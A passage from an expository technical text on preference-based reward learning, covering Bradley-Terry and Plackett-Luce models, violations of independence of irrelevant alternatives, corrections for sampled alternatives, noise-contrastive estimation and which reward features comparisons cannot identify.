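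This can go badly wrong even with a lot of data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used 52,326 comparisons to train a reward for a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. The reward predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. But the spoon approached from the front in most of the trajectories, and the reward had learned to favour moving it backwards past the face. As a result, bringing the spoon behind the person's head scored higher than feeding them. The held-out comparisons could not reveal the error because they came from the same kind of trajectories.

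### Does the judge choose between the two items?

The formula is an exact likelihood only if the judge is choosing between the two trajectories shown. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted. When annotators do this, they are choosing what to teach the system, and a reward that fits their answers describes what they want it to learn rather than their own judgment of the two trajectories.

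Judges may also have no preference, but the Bradley-Terry model gives this answer a probability of zero. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) records it as half a choice for each side, which moves the two estimated returns closer together. This convention is sensible, but the resulting objective is no longer the likelihood of the judge's answer.

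### Irrelevant alternatives and near-duplicates

The derivation started from a free choice among all trajectories, which the judge never makes. It describes the judge only if the odds between τ₁ and τ₂ stay the same when the other trajectories are taken away. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, define it for any two options x and x′ and any two choice sets X and X′ that contain both:

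$$\frac{P(x \mid X)}{P(x' \mid X)} = \frac{P(x \mid X')}{P(x' \mid X')}$$

The standard counterexample involves near-duplicate options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, imagine someone who can pass an obstacle on the left or right and likes both routes equally. The softmax gives each route a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes on the right that hardly differ from the first lowers the probability of going left to 0.25, even though the person still faces much the same decision.

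An online experiment tested this prediction. When participants had one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group had one good route on the left and three similar ones on the right. Given the first group's choices, the softmax predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. The softmax also predicts that the odds between the left route and any one right-hand route would stay at 0.9, but they would have risen to about 2.1 if the people who went right split evenly over the three routes. The second group had only 37 people, but the gap between 23% and 41% was statistically significant. The problem is likely to be common in robotics, because a robot's possible trajectories form a continuum and most of them have near-duplicates.

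Near-duplicates distort the fitted reward less in pairwise comparisons than in larger choice sets, where the reward can rank options in the wrong order. Fitting a reward to choices between the left route and one right-hand route correctly gives them almost equal returns. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 acted as the judge and picked one of GPT-4's longer answers over GPT-3.5's shorter ones about 70% of the time. When each query contained one answer from each system, the reward model predicted the judge's choice in about 70% of test pairs. When each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%. The three longer answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single short answer got 30%. A softmax fits these shares only if the short answer has a higher reward than each longer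 one.

A reward fitted to pairs can also mispredict choices from a large set. Suppose 60% of people prefer one type of message, which has ten equivalent versions, and 40% prefer another type, which has a hundred. Fitting to pairs correctly gives each message of the popular type a reward that is higher by log 1.5. But a language model that produces each message with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward will produce the popular type only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues show that some methods for training language models directly on comparisons have this flaw, because they treat the log-probability of a message as its reward.

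Isolated pairs cannot reveal whether the assumption holds. They do not single out the softmax either, as Pitis (2026) shows in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. With three options, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If the odds depend only on the difference in value, through some function ψ, then

$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$$

and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials. With two options there is no such constraint, and many other increasing curves would do as well as the logistic. To test the assumption, Pitis suggests fixing two options and checking whether their log-odds change as others are added or removed. For human judges, this would mean showing the same pair both alone and as part of larger sets. Pitis derives the softmax for choices between single actions, and leaves open whether independence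 at each step also implies it for whole trajectories.

### How the pairs came about

The probability of a data set is the probability of selecting each pair times the probability of the answer given the pair, multiplied over all pairs. The learner can ignore how the pairs were selected if the selection does not affect the answer once the pair is fixed. An experimenter can therefore pick pairs at random, or pick those whose answers are hardest to predict with the current reward model, because both rules use only information available before the judge answers.

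Filtering comparisons after they are answered, however, can distort the inferred difference in return. Suppose two judges independently compare A and B, each preferring A with probability 0.731, and the experimenter keeps the pair only if they agree. Among the pairs that remain, A wins with probability 0.731²/(0.731² + 0.269²) = 0.881. The log-odds have doubled from 1 to 2, so the learner still ranks A above B but infers that A's return is higher by 2 when the true difference is 1.

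Sometimes the person creates the winning trajectory. Jeon and colleagues discuss feedback in which someone improves the robot's trajectory, and they treat this as a comparison that the improved version wins. But the person made that version to be better, so the result was known in advance, and the pairwise formula ignores all the other improvements the person could have made.

Automatic labels raise a similar problem. Brown and colleagues note that one can generate preferences by adding noise to a demonstrator's behaviour and labelling the noisier trajectory as worse. The label then depends on how much noise was added, so the noisier trajectory is labelled worse even if it happens to go well. Khorasani and colleagues generate pairs of actions and always label the one with the higher estimated value as preferred. This rule corresponds to a judge with infinite β, and a Bradley-Terry reward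 fitted to such labels can keep widening the gaps between values without limit.

### Luck

When outcomes are random, the demonstration model of Ziebart and colleagues also multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions. These factors cancel in a pair only if they are equal for both trajectories. In the earlier example, the choice was between a certain return of 1 and a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. If a judge compares a clip of the sure option with a clip of a winning gamble, the demonstration model conditioned on this pair gives the winning clip odds of 0.1 × e³ to 1, or a probability of 0.67. The Bradley-Terry model omits the factor of 0.1 and gives 0.95. Omitting it is reasonable if the judge goes by outcomes, because the gamble in the clip has already paid off.

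A judge might instead ask which decision was wiser. The gamble is worth 0.4 on average, so if the judge's choices follow the softmax on average returns, the judge prefers the winning clip with probability 0.35. A learner that assumes the judge compares actual returns would then infer that winning 4 is worth less than receiving 1. Knox and colleagues give the example of buying a lottery ticket, a bad decision that a model based on actual returns can favour when the ticket wins.

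They suspected that people can judge in either way and that training or interface design can influence which they use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this influence while keeping the underlying reward the same. They studied three quantities that judges might use: return, regret, and the change in expected return, which is a clip's return plus the change in the best return still achievable between its start and its end. Showing judges each clip's return or regret, or training them to follow a particular model, brought their answers close to the intended model. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others. The training did not always carry over to a new task, where judges' answers no longer fitted one of the models.

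The distinction between return and regret matters less for language models. Knox and colleagues show that the two give the same probabilities if outcomes are certain and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Language models meet the first condition because adding a given piece of text to a response always has the same result, and two complete responses to the same prompt meet the other two.

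## Could a demonstration likelihood sample its denominator instead?

A learner can turn any demonstration into a pair by adding a second trajectory and marking the demonstration as better. The pairwise loss then applies unchanged, and Z disappears. But nobody compared the two trajectories, because the learner added the second one afterwards.

When a judge compares two trajectories, how the experimenter picks the pair does not matter as long as the choice does not depend on the judge's answer. When the denominator is sampled for a demonstration, the demonstration is the answer and the pair always contains it, so the likelihood has to account for how the pair depends on the answer.

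### Flats and houses

Economists faced this problem when modelling where people live. McFadden (1978), in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, assumed that households choose homes by the softmax rule, which economists call the logit model. Each home i has an attractiveness Vᵢ, which corresponds to βR here. A city has too many homes to list, so the analyst keeps the chosen home and samples a few others.

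Dekker and Bansal (2021), in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, note that leaving terms out of the denominator overstates the probability of the choice for any given parameters. This alone need not distort the fitted parameters. The distortion comes from sampling some alternatives more readily than others. Suppose a city has 900 flats and 100 houses, all equally attractive, so that 90% of households choose a flat. The analyst pairs each chosen home with a random one of the other type, so the household chose the flat in 90% of pairs. A softmax fitted to these pairs estimates that flats are more attractive by log 9, about 2.2, when the true difference is zero.

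McFadden's correction uses the probability π(D | i) that the analyst ends up with the set D if the household chose i. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that i was the choice, given D, is

$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{\pi(D \mid i)\exp(V_i)}{\sum_{j \in D} \pi(D \mid j)\exp(V_j)}$$

The full denominator divides every term, so it cancels. In practice, the analyst adds log π(D | j) to each Vⱼ before fitting. A particular flat and house form a pair with probability 1/100 if the household chose the flat and 1/900 if it chose the house. The correction therefore adds log 9 more to the flat's V than to the house's. This accounts for how often the flat is chosen over the house in the sampled pairs, so the fitted difference in attractiveness falls to zero.

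With this correction, the estimates are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true parameters as the data grow. This requires that the softmax holds for the full set of homes and that any home in D could have led to the same D if it had been chosen.

If π(D | j) is the same for every j in D, the correction cancels too. McFadden calls this uniform conditioning, and it holds if the analyst draws the other alternatives uniformly at random. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) gives an example with ten alternatives, where the analyst keeps the chosen one and draws two of the other nine. Each possible set of three then has probability 1/36, whichever member was chosen. A demonstration paired with one uniformly random alternative therefore needs only the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

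The correction does not fix violations of the softmax's assumptions. Guevara and Ben-Akiva warn that large choice sets easily break these assumptions, because nearby homes share features that the analyst does not observe. Near-duplicate trajectories cause the same problem.

### What the pairwise score measures

Suppose the demonstrator produces trajectories with density p, a sampler independently produces alternatives with density q, and the learner always labels the demonstration as better. Because the label is always the same, the information comes from how often each trajectory appears as the demonstration and how often it appears as the sample.

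A pair of trajectories a and b can arise in two ways. Either a was the demonstration and b the sample, with probability p(a)q(b), or the reverse, with probability p(b)q(a). Given the pair, the probability that a was the demonstration is

$$\frac{p(a)q(b)}{p(a)q(b)+p(b)q(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right)$$

The Bradley-Terry model gives this event the probability σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s is the fitted score. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible score, the two match for every pair, so

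$$s(\tau) = \log p(\tau) - \log q(\tau) + \text{constant}$$

If the demonstrator follows the softmax rule, log p is βR − log Z, and the score is βR − log q plus a constant. The score equals the scaled return βR plus a constant only if q is uniform.

To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose trajectories A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1. The sampler already draws better trajectories more often, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives scores relative to C.

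| | Return | Demonstrator's probability | Sampler's probability | Fitted score | Fitted score with log q added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The uncorrected score ranks C above B because the demonstrator produces B less often than the sampler does. The learner can add log q to the score after training, or replace s with s − log q in the loss so that s converges to log p. This is McFadden's correction again, since π({a, b} | a) is q(b) and π({a, b} | b) is q(a).

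When outcomes are random, p also contains the transition probabilities, but if the sampler acts in the same environment, q contains them too and they cancel. The learner then only has to correct for the probabilities of the sampler's actions, which it knows, so it doesn't need a model of the environment.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Statisticians call this idea noise-contrastive estimation. According to *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022), Gutmann and Hyvärinen first proposed it to fit models without calculating their partition functions. In the original form, a classifier takes one item at a time and estimates whether it is real data or noise from a known distribution.

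Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analysed a ranking version, which picks out the real item y₀ from a set that also contains K noise items, called negatives. It maximizes the average of

$$\log\frac{\exp(s(y_0) - \log q(y_0))}{\sum_{k=0}^{K}\exp(s(y_k) - \log q(y_k))}$$

With K = 1, this is the corrected pairwise loss. Ma and Collins proved that the estimates are consistent for any K ≥ 1 if the model can represent the true distribution and the noise can produce every item. Importance sampling of Z, as in guided cost learning, has a weaker guarantee because its estimate of the log-likelihood's gradient is biased for any finite number of samples, and the bias vanishes only as that number grows.

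The classifier version needs a stronger assumption when the data come with different inputs, such as prompts. It learns one constant in place of log Z, but each input has its own Z. Ma and Collins give an example with two inputs whose partition functions are 4 and 6. Even with unlimited data, the classifier estimates the odds between two outputs at 3 to 7, when the true odds are 1 to 3. It can recover the true odds if its score is flexible enough to absorb log Z for every input. The ranking version compares only outputs for the same input, so Z cancels within each set.

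### How many negatives, and which ones

Consistency doesn't determine how much data the learner needs. Ma and Collins show that, for large enough K, the mean squared errors of the ranking method and the full likelihood differ by at most a constant divided by √K. They also trained language models to predict the next word in a standard collection of newspaper text, drawing negatives according to word frequency. For their smallest model, the full likelihood gave a test perplexity of 111.5 (lower is better), while the ranking method gave 113.8 with 200 negatives and 110.6 with 1,600.

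Those negatives were single words, and whole trajectories are much harder to cover. Dekker and Bansal cite advice to sample at least an eighth of the full choice set, and preferably a quarter. An eighth of the 1.1 trillion sequences of twenty moves is about 137 billion.

The quality of the negatives therefore matters a great deal, because pairwise updates shrink as the model becomes surer of the correct label. A uniformly random string of 100 pieces of text is almost always gibberish. The learner soon recognises it with near certainty, and then learns little from further pairs about the difference between a good response and a mediocre one. Dekker and Bansal describe the same problem with travel destinations. Most people travel to nearby places, so an analyst who samples uniformly from a very large set needs a prohibitively large sample. The remedy is to sample plausible alternatives more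 often and correct for the unequal sampling.

Uniform negatives need no correction, but they are nearly useless in a large space. Realistic negatives are informative, but the uncorrected score flattens as q approaches p. If q equals p, the score is constant and all the information about the reward is in log q. A good sampler also requires a good policy, which brings back part of the planning that the pairwise loss seemed to avoid.

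Uniform conditioning has another advantage for Bayesian learning. Dekker and Bansal prove that uniform conditioning is sufficient for minimizing the expected loss of information about the whole distribution over parameters. Other sampling rules have no such guarantee, even with McFadden's correction.

### The discriminator's score

In adversarial imitation, the negatives are the current policy's trajectories, so they become more realistic as training goes on. For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), so its log-odds are log p − log q, the same score as before.

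The version that Finn and colleagues showed to be equivalent to guided cost learning subtracts log q inside the discriminator. The remaining part then converges to the demonstrator's log-density, which does not depend on the current policy and, with β = 1, equals the return minus log Z.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method by Ho and Ermon, leaves out this correction. Finn and colleagues point out that the reward then remains implicit in the discriminator and cannot be recovered, so the user keeps the policy and discards the discriminator. As the policy approaches the demonstrator, q approaches p and the best discriminator's log-odds approach zero everywhere. This is a sign that imitation has succeeded, but the final discriminator is useless as a reward because it cannot tell good behaviour from bad.

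### Manufactured preferences

Many methods generate comparisons without asking a judge. The density ratio shows what their scores measure.

The simplest method labels demonstrations as better than random rollouts. If the random policy chooses uniformly among |A| actions, the actions in a T-step trajectory have probability |A|^−T. This is the same for all trajectories of equal length, so the score learned from a softmax demonstrator is βR plus a constant. When lengths vary, the uncorrected score also includes an extra log |A| for every step. In the rug room, with four directions and β = 1, the owner's reward of −1 per move would appear as −1 + 1.39 = +0.39. The robot would learn to value delay, because any particular long trajectory is unlikely under random moves.

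D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum introduced in 2019, trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, runs it with increasing amounts of random noise, and labels less noisy trajectories as better. Suppose there are four actions, the copied policy chooses one in each state, and the two noise levels replace that choice with a uniformly random action 20% and 60% of the time. At the lower level, the policy's original choice has probability 0.85 and each other action has probability 0.05. At the higher level, these probabilities are 0.55 and 0.15. The best-fitting score adds log(0.85/0.55) = 0.44 for every action that matches the copied policy's choice and log(0.05/0.15) = −1.10 for every other action, so it measures resemblance to the copied policy, regardless of what the demonstrator wanted.

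Getting a reward from these labels requires assuming that noise lowers the true return and restricting the reward network so that it must model the cause. For example, a network given only the robot's position may learn to penalize crossing the rug because noisier trajectories cross it more often. But it may also penalize harmless things that noise makes more common, such as visits to the corners of the room, because the labels alone don't distinguish harmful effects of noise from harmless ones. With several noise levels, a single score also has to fit several density ratios, so it is generally a compromise between them.

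Creating negatives by altering the demonstration can work better. Suppose the environment is deterministic, all trajectories have the same length, and the learner replaces each action with a random different one with some fixed probability. Changing trajectory a into trajectory b takes as many replacements as changing b into a, so both changes are equally likely and uniform conditioning holds. If the demonstrator follows the softmax rule, the ordinary pairwise loss then recovers βR up to a constant, and the negatives are close enough to the demonstration to be informative. The softmax rule already allows for mistakes by the demonstrator, so it is not a problem that an altered copy is sometimes better than the original.

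*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026), a dissertation at North Carolina State University, uses real outcomes instead of artificial noise. It fits a reward to hospital records of patients at risk of septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure caused by infection. The records come from two American health systems and a public intensive-care database, each with between 1,863 and 4,094 shock cases and as many patients without shock. The loss pairs every trajectory that avoided shock with every trajectory that ended in it, and treats the one that avoided shock as preferred.

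No clinician made these comparisons. In a plain version of this loss, p would be the density of trajectories among patients who avoided shock and q the density among those who did not. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)} = \log\frac{P(\text{no shock} \mid \tau)}{P(\text{shock} \mid \tau)} + \text{constant}$$

so the score would be a prognosis. It would be high for patients who were never very ill, and it could penalize a helpful treatment that doctors give mostly to the sickest. To serve as a reward for choosing treatments, it would need records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and avoiding shock would have to be the only goal.

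Islam's actual score is harder to interpret because it weights each step partly by how common the chosen treatment was among similar patients with the same kind of outcome. Two patients with identical records could therefore have different scores if only one went into shock. Islam calculates these weights separately for patients at high and low initial risk, but the loss still pairs patients across the two groups.

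The shock cases did help in Islam's tests. When Islam removed them and fitted a demonstration likelihood to the good outcomes alone, the Jaccard score, which measures overlap between predicted and actual treatments, fell from 0.794 to 0.540 on the Mayo Clinic data and from 0.890 to 0.776 on the intensive-care data. The area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.670 to 0.655 on the Mayo data. Both scores measure how well the predictions match what clinicians did, so neither shows that the learned reward would lead to better treatment.

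## What does ranking more than two trajectories add?

An experimenter who shows a judge K trajectories can ask for a full ranking instead of a single preference. The Plackett-Luce model gives the likelihood of that ranking, and this likelihood still involves only the K trajectories shown.

### Choosing the best, again and again

In this model, the judge picks the best of the K trajectories by the softmax rule, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until none remain. If τ₍₁₎ comes first in the ranking and τ₍K₎ last, the probability of the ranking is the product of these choices:

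$$P(\tau_{(1)} \succ \dots \succ \tau_{(K)}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_{(k)}))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(\beta R(\tau_{(j)}))}$$

With K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Each denominator equals the next one plus a single new term, so one pass from the bottom of the ranking to the top computes them all. Take the earlier trajectories A, B and C, with returns of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1. For the ranking A, B, C, the denominators from the bottom up are 1, 1 + 2.72 = 3.72 and 3.72 + 7.39 = 11.11. The probability is

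$$\frac{7.39}{11.11}\times\frac{2.72}{3.72}\times\frac{1}{1} = 0.486$$

At each stage, the gradient is the demonstration gradient with the remaining trajectories in place of all possible ones.

Ranking models, like pairwise models, learn only differences between returns, because a constant added to all K returns cancels at every stage, as it does in the demonstration likelihood. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, fix the sum of the values at zero for this reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly states that ranking models learn an absolute reward scale.

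### A ranking is not a bundle of separate comparisons

A ranking of K trajectories implies K(K−1)/2 pairwise results. For the ranking A, B, C, multiplying the three Bradley-Terry probabilities gives 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.471, slightly less than the ranking likelihood of 0.486. Over all six possible rankings, these products sum to 0.873. The remaining 0.127 is the probability that three separate comparisons form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse), which cannot happen in a ranking.

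In an equivalent version of the model described by Khetan and Oh, the judge adds independent Gumbel noise to each return and sorts the totals. Within a ranking, A has the same noise when compared with B as when compared with C, so the two results are correlated. In separate comparisons, the judge draws new noise each time.

Engineers often ignore these links. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, cite the example of InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. Its developers split each human ranking into all K(K−1)/2 pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to them. Splitting a ranking into pairs and fitting it whole both require evaluating the same K returns, so with a large neural network the two methods take similar amounts of computation.

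Splitting a ranking into pairs works because each pair, taken alone, has the correct probability. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) shows that the probability of one item ranking above another under Plackett-Luce is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. In the example, A ranks above B in ABC, ACB and CAB, whose probabilities of 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066 add up to 0.731.

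Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators converge to the true reward if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, people follow the Plackett-Luce model, and the compared items vary enough in their features. The full likelihood has lower variance when the data set is large. They tested this in simulations with K = 4 and K = 9, between 10 and 500 rankings, and randomly drawn rewards with three features. Both estimators converged, but the full likelihood had lower error, and the gap was wider at K = 9.

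For limited data, however, Zhu and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for the full likelihood than for split pairs. The error bound for the full likelihood grows as K², while the bound for split pairs has no such factor. They attribute this difference to a loose analysis of the full likelihood.

### How much a ranking is worth

The size of the gap is easy to calculate if the K trajectories have equal true returns and the reward is a weighted sum of features. The information in a choice among m trajectories is then proportional to the variance of their features, which for randomly drawn trajectories is proportional to 1 − 1/m on average. Adding up the stages shows that a full ranking is worth

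$$2\left(K - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} - \dots - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

independent comparisons of random pairs. A similar calculation for split pairs, which allows for the shared noise, gives 3K(K−1)/(2(K+1)).

| Trajectories shown | Pairs implied by a ranking | Worth of a ranking, full likelihood | Worth of a ranking, split into pairs | Worth of naming only the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
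| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

Splitting a ranking of K trajectories into pairs loses 6% of the information at K = 4 and 12% at K = 9, and the loss approaches 25% as K grows. It harms uncertainty estimates more, because a Bayesian learner that treats the 36 pairs from a nine-way ranking as independent behaves as if it had more than three times as much evidence as it has.

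The full likelihood is also more efficient only if the model is right. The judge in the earlier example picked GPT-4's longer answers about Oppenheimer over GPT-3.5's shorter ones 70% of the time. Suppose this judge ranks three long answers and one short one, putting the short one last 70% of the time and first otherwise. A reward fitted to the split pairs correctly predicts that a long answer beats the short one 70% of the time. A reward fitted with the full likelihood predicts 80%, because each ranking with the short answer last adds three choices against it, while each ranking with it first adds only one choice in its favour.

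### Which pairs can a learner keep?

Judges often give less than a full ranking. If a judge names only the best of K trajectories, the likelihood is a single softmax over those K, which is the first stage of the ranking model. A learner can also split this answer into K − 1 pairs in which the winner beats each of the others. The estimates remain consistent because the relative odds of any two trajectories winning the whole set depend only on those two.

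Naming the worst trajectory is different, because treating the answer as separate pairwise comparisons can bias the fitted returns. In the rug room, the two detours each have a return of 4 and the straight route has a return of 2. Suppose the owner's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model with β = 1, but the owner reports only the last place. The straight route is last with probability 0.825, and each detour with probability 0.0875. If the learner records that the other two routes each beat the worst one, each detour will beat the straight route about 9.4 times as often as it loses to it. The fitted difference in return is then log 9.4, about 2.24, instead of 2, and more data will not correct the error.

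Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, worked out which ways of splitting rankings into pairs are consistent. Khetan and Oh explain that a learner who keeps one comparison between an item and something ranked below it must keep that item's comparisons with everything below it, and weight them equally. Each item was chosen from a set containing itself and everything ranked below it, so these comparisons have the correct odds for the same reason as before. Splitting a full ranking into all its pairs follows this rule.

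Keeping only neighbouring pairs distorts the odds. In the example with A, B and C, A is directly above C with probability 0.394 and directly below with probability 0.095, which gives odds of 4.2 to 1 instead of the true 7.4 to 1. The most common ranking, A, B, C, places A first and C last, but it contributes no comparison between them because they are not neighbours.

For partial rankings, the rule can greatly reduce computation. Suppose someone says which item is tenth and which nine are better, without ordering the nine. The likelihood sums the probabilities of all 9! = 362,880 orders of those nine, while a consistent split uses only the comparisons between the tenth item and those below it. Khetan and Oh give an example with six items, in which a is best, e is fifth, f is last, and the order of b, c and d is only partly known. The answers imply 13 pairwise results, but a consistent split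 keeps only six: a beats each of the other five, and e beats f.

Discarding the other results reduces accuracy. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) proposes a compromise that keeps some comparisons between groups of items but requires more computation.

*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) extends the theory to uneven data, where sets differ in size and some items appear much more often than others. Estimates from full rankings, top choices and pairs split from the rankings all converge if the comparisons connect the items well enough.

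### From pairs to demonstrations

A best-of-K choice becomes a demonstration when the K options include every possible trajectory, because the softmax denominator is then the partition function Z and the likelihood is exactly the maximum-entropy one. Pairs and demonstrations are therefore the two ends of a range, and larger choice sets require more computation, up to the full sum over all trajectories.

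Zhu and colleagues use this link to derive what they describe as the first sample-complexity bound for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, meaning a bound on how much data it needs. They assume certain outcomes and a reward with d features. Let N be the largest number of trajectories available from any starting state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error in the reward weights after n demonstrations is at most proportional to

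$$\frac{N^2\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{n}$$

plus a regularization term, where the constant depends on the range of possible rewards and the error counts only in directions in which the trajectories differ. For the 4,096 sequences of six moves in the rug room, N² is about 17 million.

This bound is probably far too pessimistic. In the equal-returns case, naming the best of K trajectories gives slightly more information as K grows, approaching that of two pairwise comparisons, so a demonstration doesn't become less informative because the person had more options. Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting a demonstration into comparisons with the other trajectories could improve the bound. But there are N − 1 such comparisons, so this would still take a lot of computation. Keeping only a few of them, drawn uniformly at random, leaves sampled pairs, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula already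 handles.

The limit of two comparisons fits a more general result in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018). A learner that sees only the winner of each set is not guaranteed to learn a ranking at a faster rate than from pairs, even if it chooses the sets itself. An individual choice can still be very informative if returns differ widely.

### Can judges and learners use longer rankings?

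Long rankings are hard for people. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask for preferences over no more than seven options, because human memory and attention are limited. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that rankings burden annotators more but carry more information. By the table's estimate, ranking seven trajectories is worthwhile if it takes less time than about nine separate comparisons. This assumes that the judge orders the bottom of the list as carefully as the top, since the model uses the same β at every stage. If the judge may not do so, the experimenter can ask for only the top few places in order, which still allows a consistent split.

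Until recently, theoretical results did not show that longer rankings help. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, list earlier error bounds that grow as K² or K³, where K is the number of options in each ranking. Their algorithm asks the judge to rank the sets of options with the highest uncertainty. After T rankings, the gap between its policy and the best one is at most on the order of d/√(KT), where d is the feature dimension, so the guarantee improves with K. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of d/(K√T).

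In Lee and colleagues' experiments, performance improved as K increased, but splitting rankings into pairs worked better than using the full likelihood. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns estimators that exactly maximize their objectives on a large data set. Lee and colleagues' algorithm instead takes a small step for each stage or pair, so a ranking of five trajectories produces five steps with the full likelihood and ten with pairs.

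Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, directly compared the full ranking likelihood with splitting each ranking into pairs. They used an AI judge, so fatigue was not a factor. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that accepts images, ranked groups of K images from a simulated robot arm's attempts by how close each was to completing the task. The reward therefore applied to single moments instead of whole trajectories. In each of 182 rounds, the model ranked four groups, and the researchers updated the reward and then the policy. The table gives the final success rates, averaged over five runs, with the full likelihood first and split pairs second.

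| Task | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 74% and 83% | 86% and 84% | 81% and 89% |
| Closing a door | 40% and 44% | 48% and 52% | 54% and 47% |
| Pressing a button | 22% and 36% | 41% and 45% | 26% and 7% |

The full likelihood did better in three of the nine cases. The largest difference, on the button-pressing task with K = 5, had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after Katkuri and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. The standard errors ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points. In the equal-returns case, splitting a five-way ranking loses only 8% of the information, and five runs are too few to detect such a small effect.

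Longer rankings did not clearly beat plain comparisons either. With four pairs per round, the success rates were 89% for the drawer, 39% for the door and 38% for the button. Training on the simulator's own reward gave 86%, 100% and 88%. On the drawer task, the pairwise reward already did as well as the simulator's, so a better likelihood could help little. On the other two tasks, all the learned rewards did much worse than the simulator's, and the judge may have been the main problem. Katkuri and colleagues report that the vision-language models they tried were sensitive to changes in camera view and struggled with more complex scenes.

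## Which features of the reward can comparisons not determine?

More answers and longer rankings reduce the random error in a fitted reward. Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, because different rewards can predict exactly the same answers. Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards are indistinguishable for several kinds of data. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the purpose. If the learner only needs the best policy, and all the rewards that fit the data have the same one, it can use any of them.

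### Rewards that fit the same data

The best-known change of this kind is potential shaping. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the task, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the terms for intermediate states cancel along a trajectory, and only the first and last states matter. Suppose Φ is 5 for one of the cells in the rug room that the rug covers and zero for all others. Stepping onto that cell then earns −3 + 5 = 2, and the step that leaves it earns 5 less than before, so the return of every complete trip stays the same. If Φ is also nonzero at the start, the returns of all complete trips change by the same amount.

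Skalse and colleagues define several other changes. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Scaling multiplies all rewards by a positive constant. A mask arbitrarily changes the rewards of certain steps, such as steps that are impossible or that no trajectory from a starting state can reach.

The table shows the results proved for unlimited data. The demonstrator follows the softmax policy, noisy judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and noiseless judges always choose the option with the higher return. A fragment is a stretch of a trajectory that can begin in any state and have any length.

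| Unlimited data | Reward changes that leave the data the same | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal demonstrations | Any potential shaping, redistribution, any change to unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, any change to unreachable steps | Yes |
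| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Scaling, any change to impossible steps and, in some environments, other changes that preserve the order of rewards | Not always |
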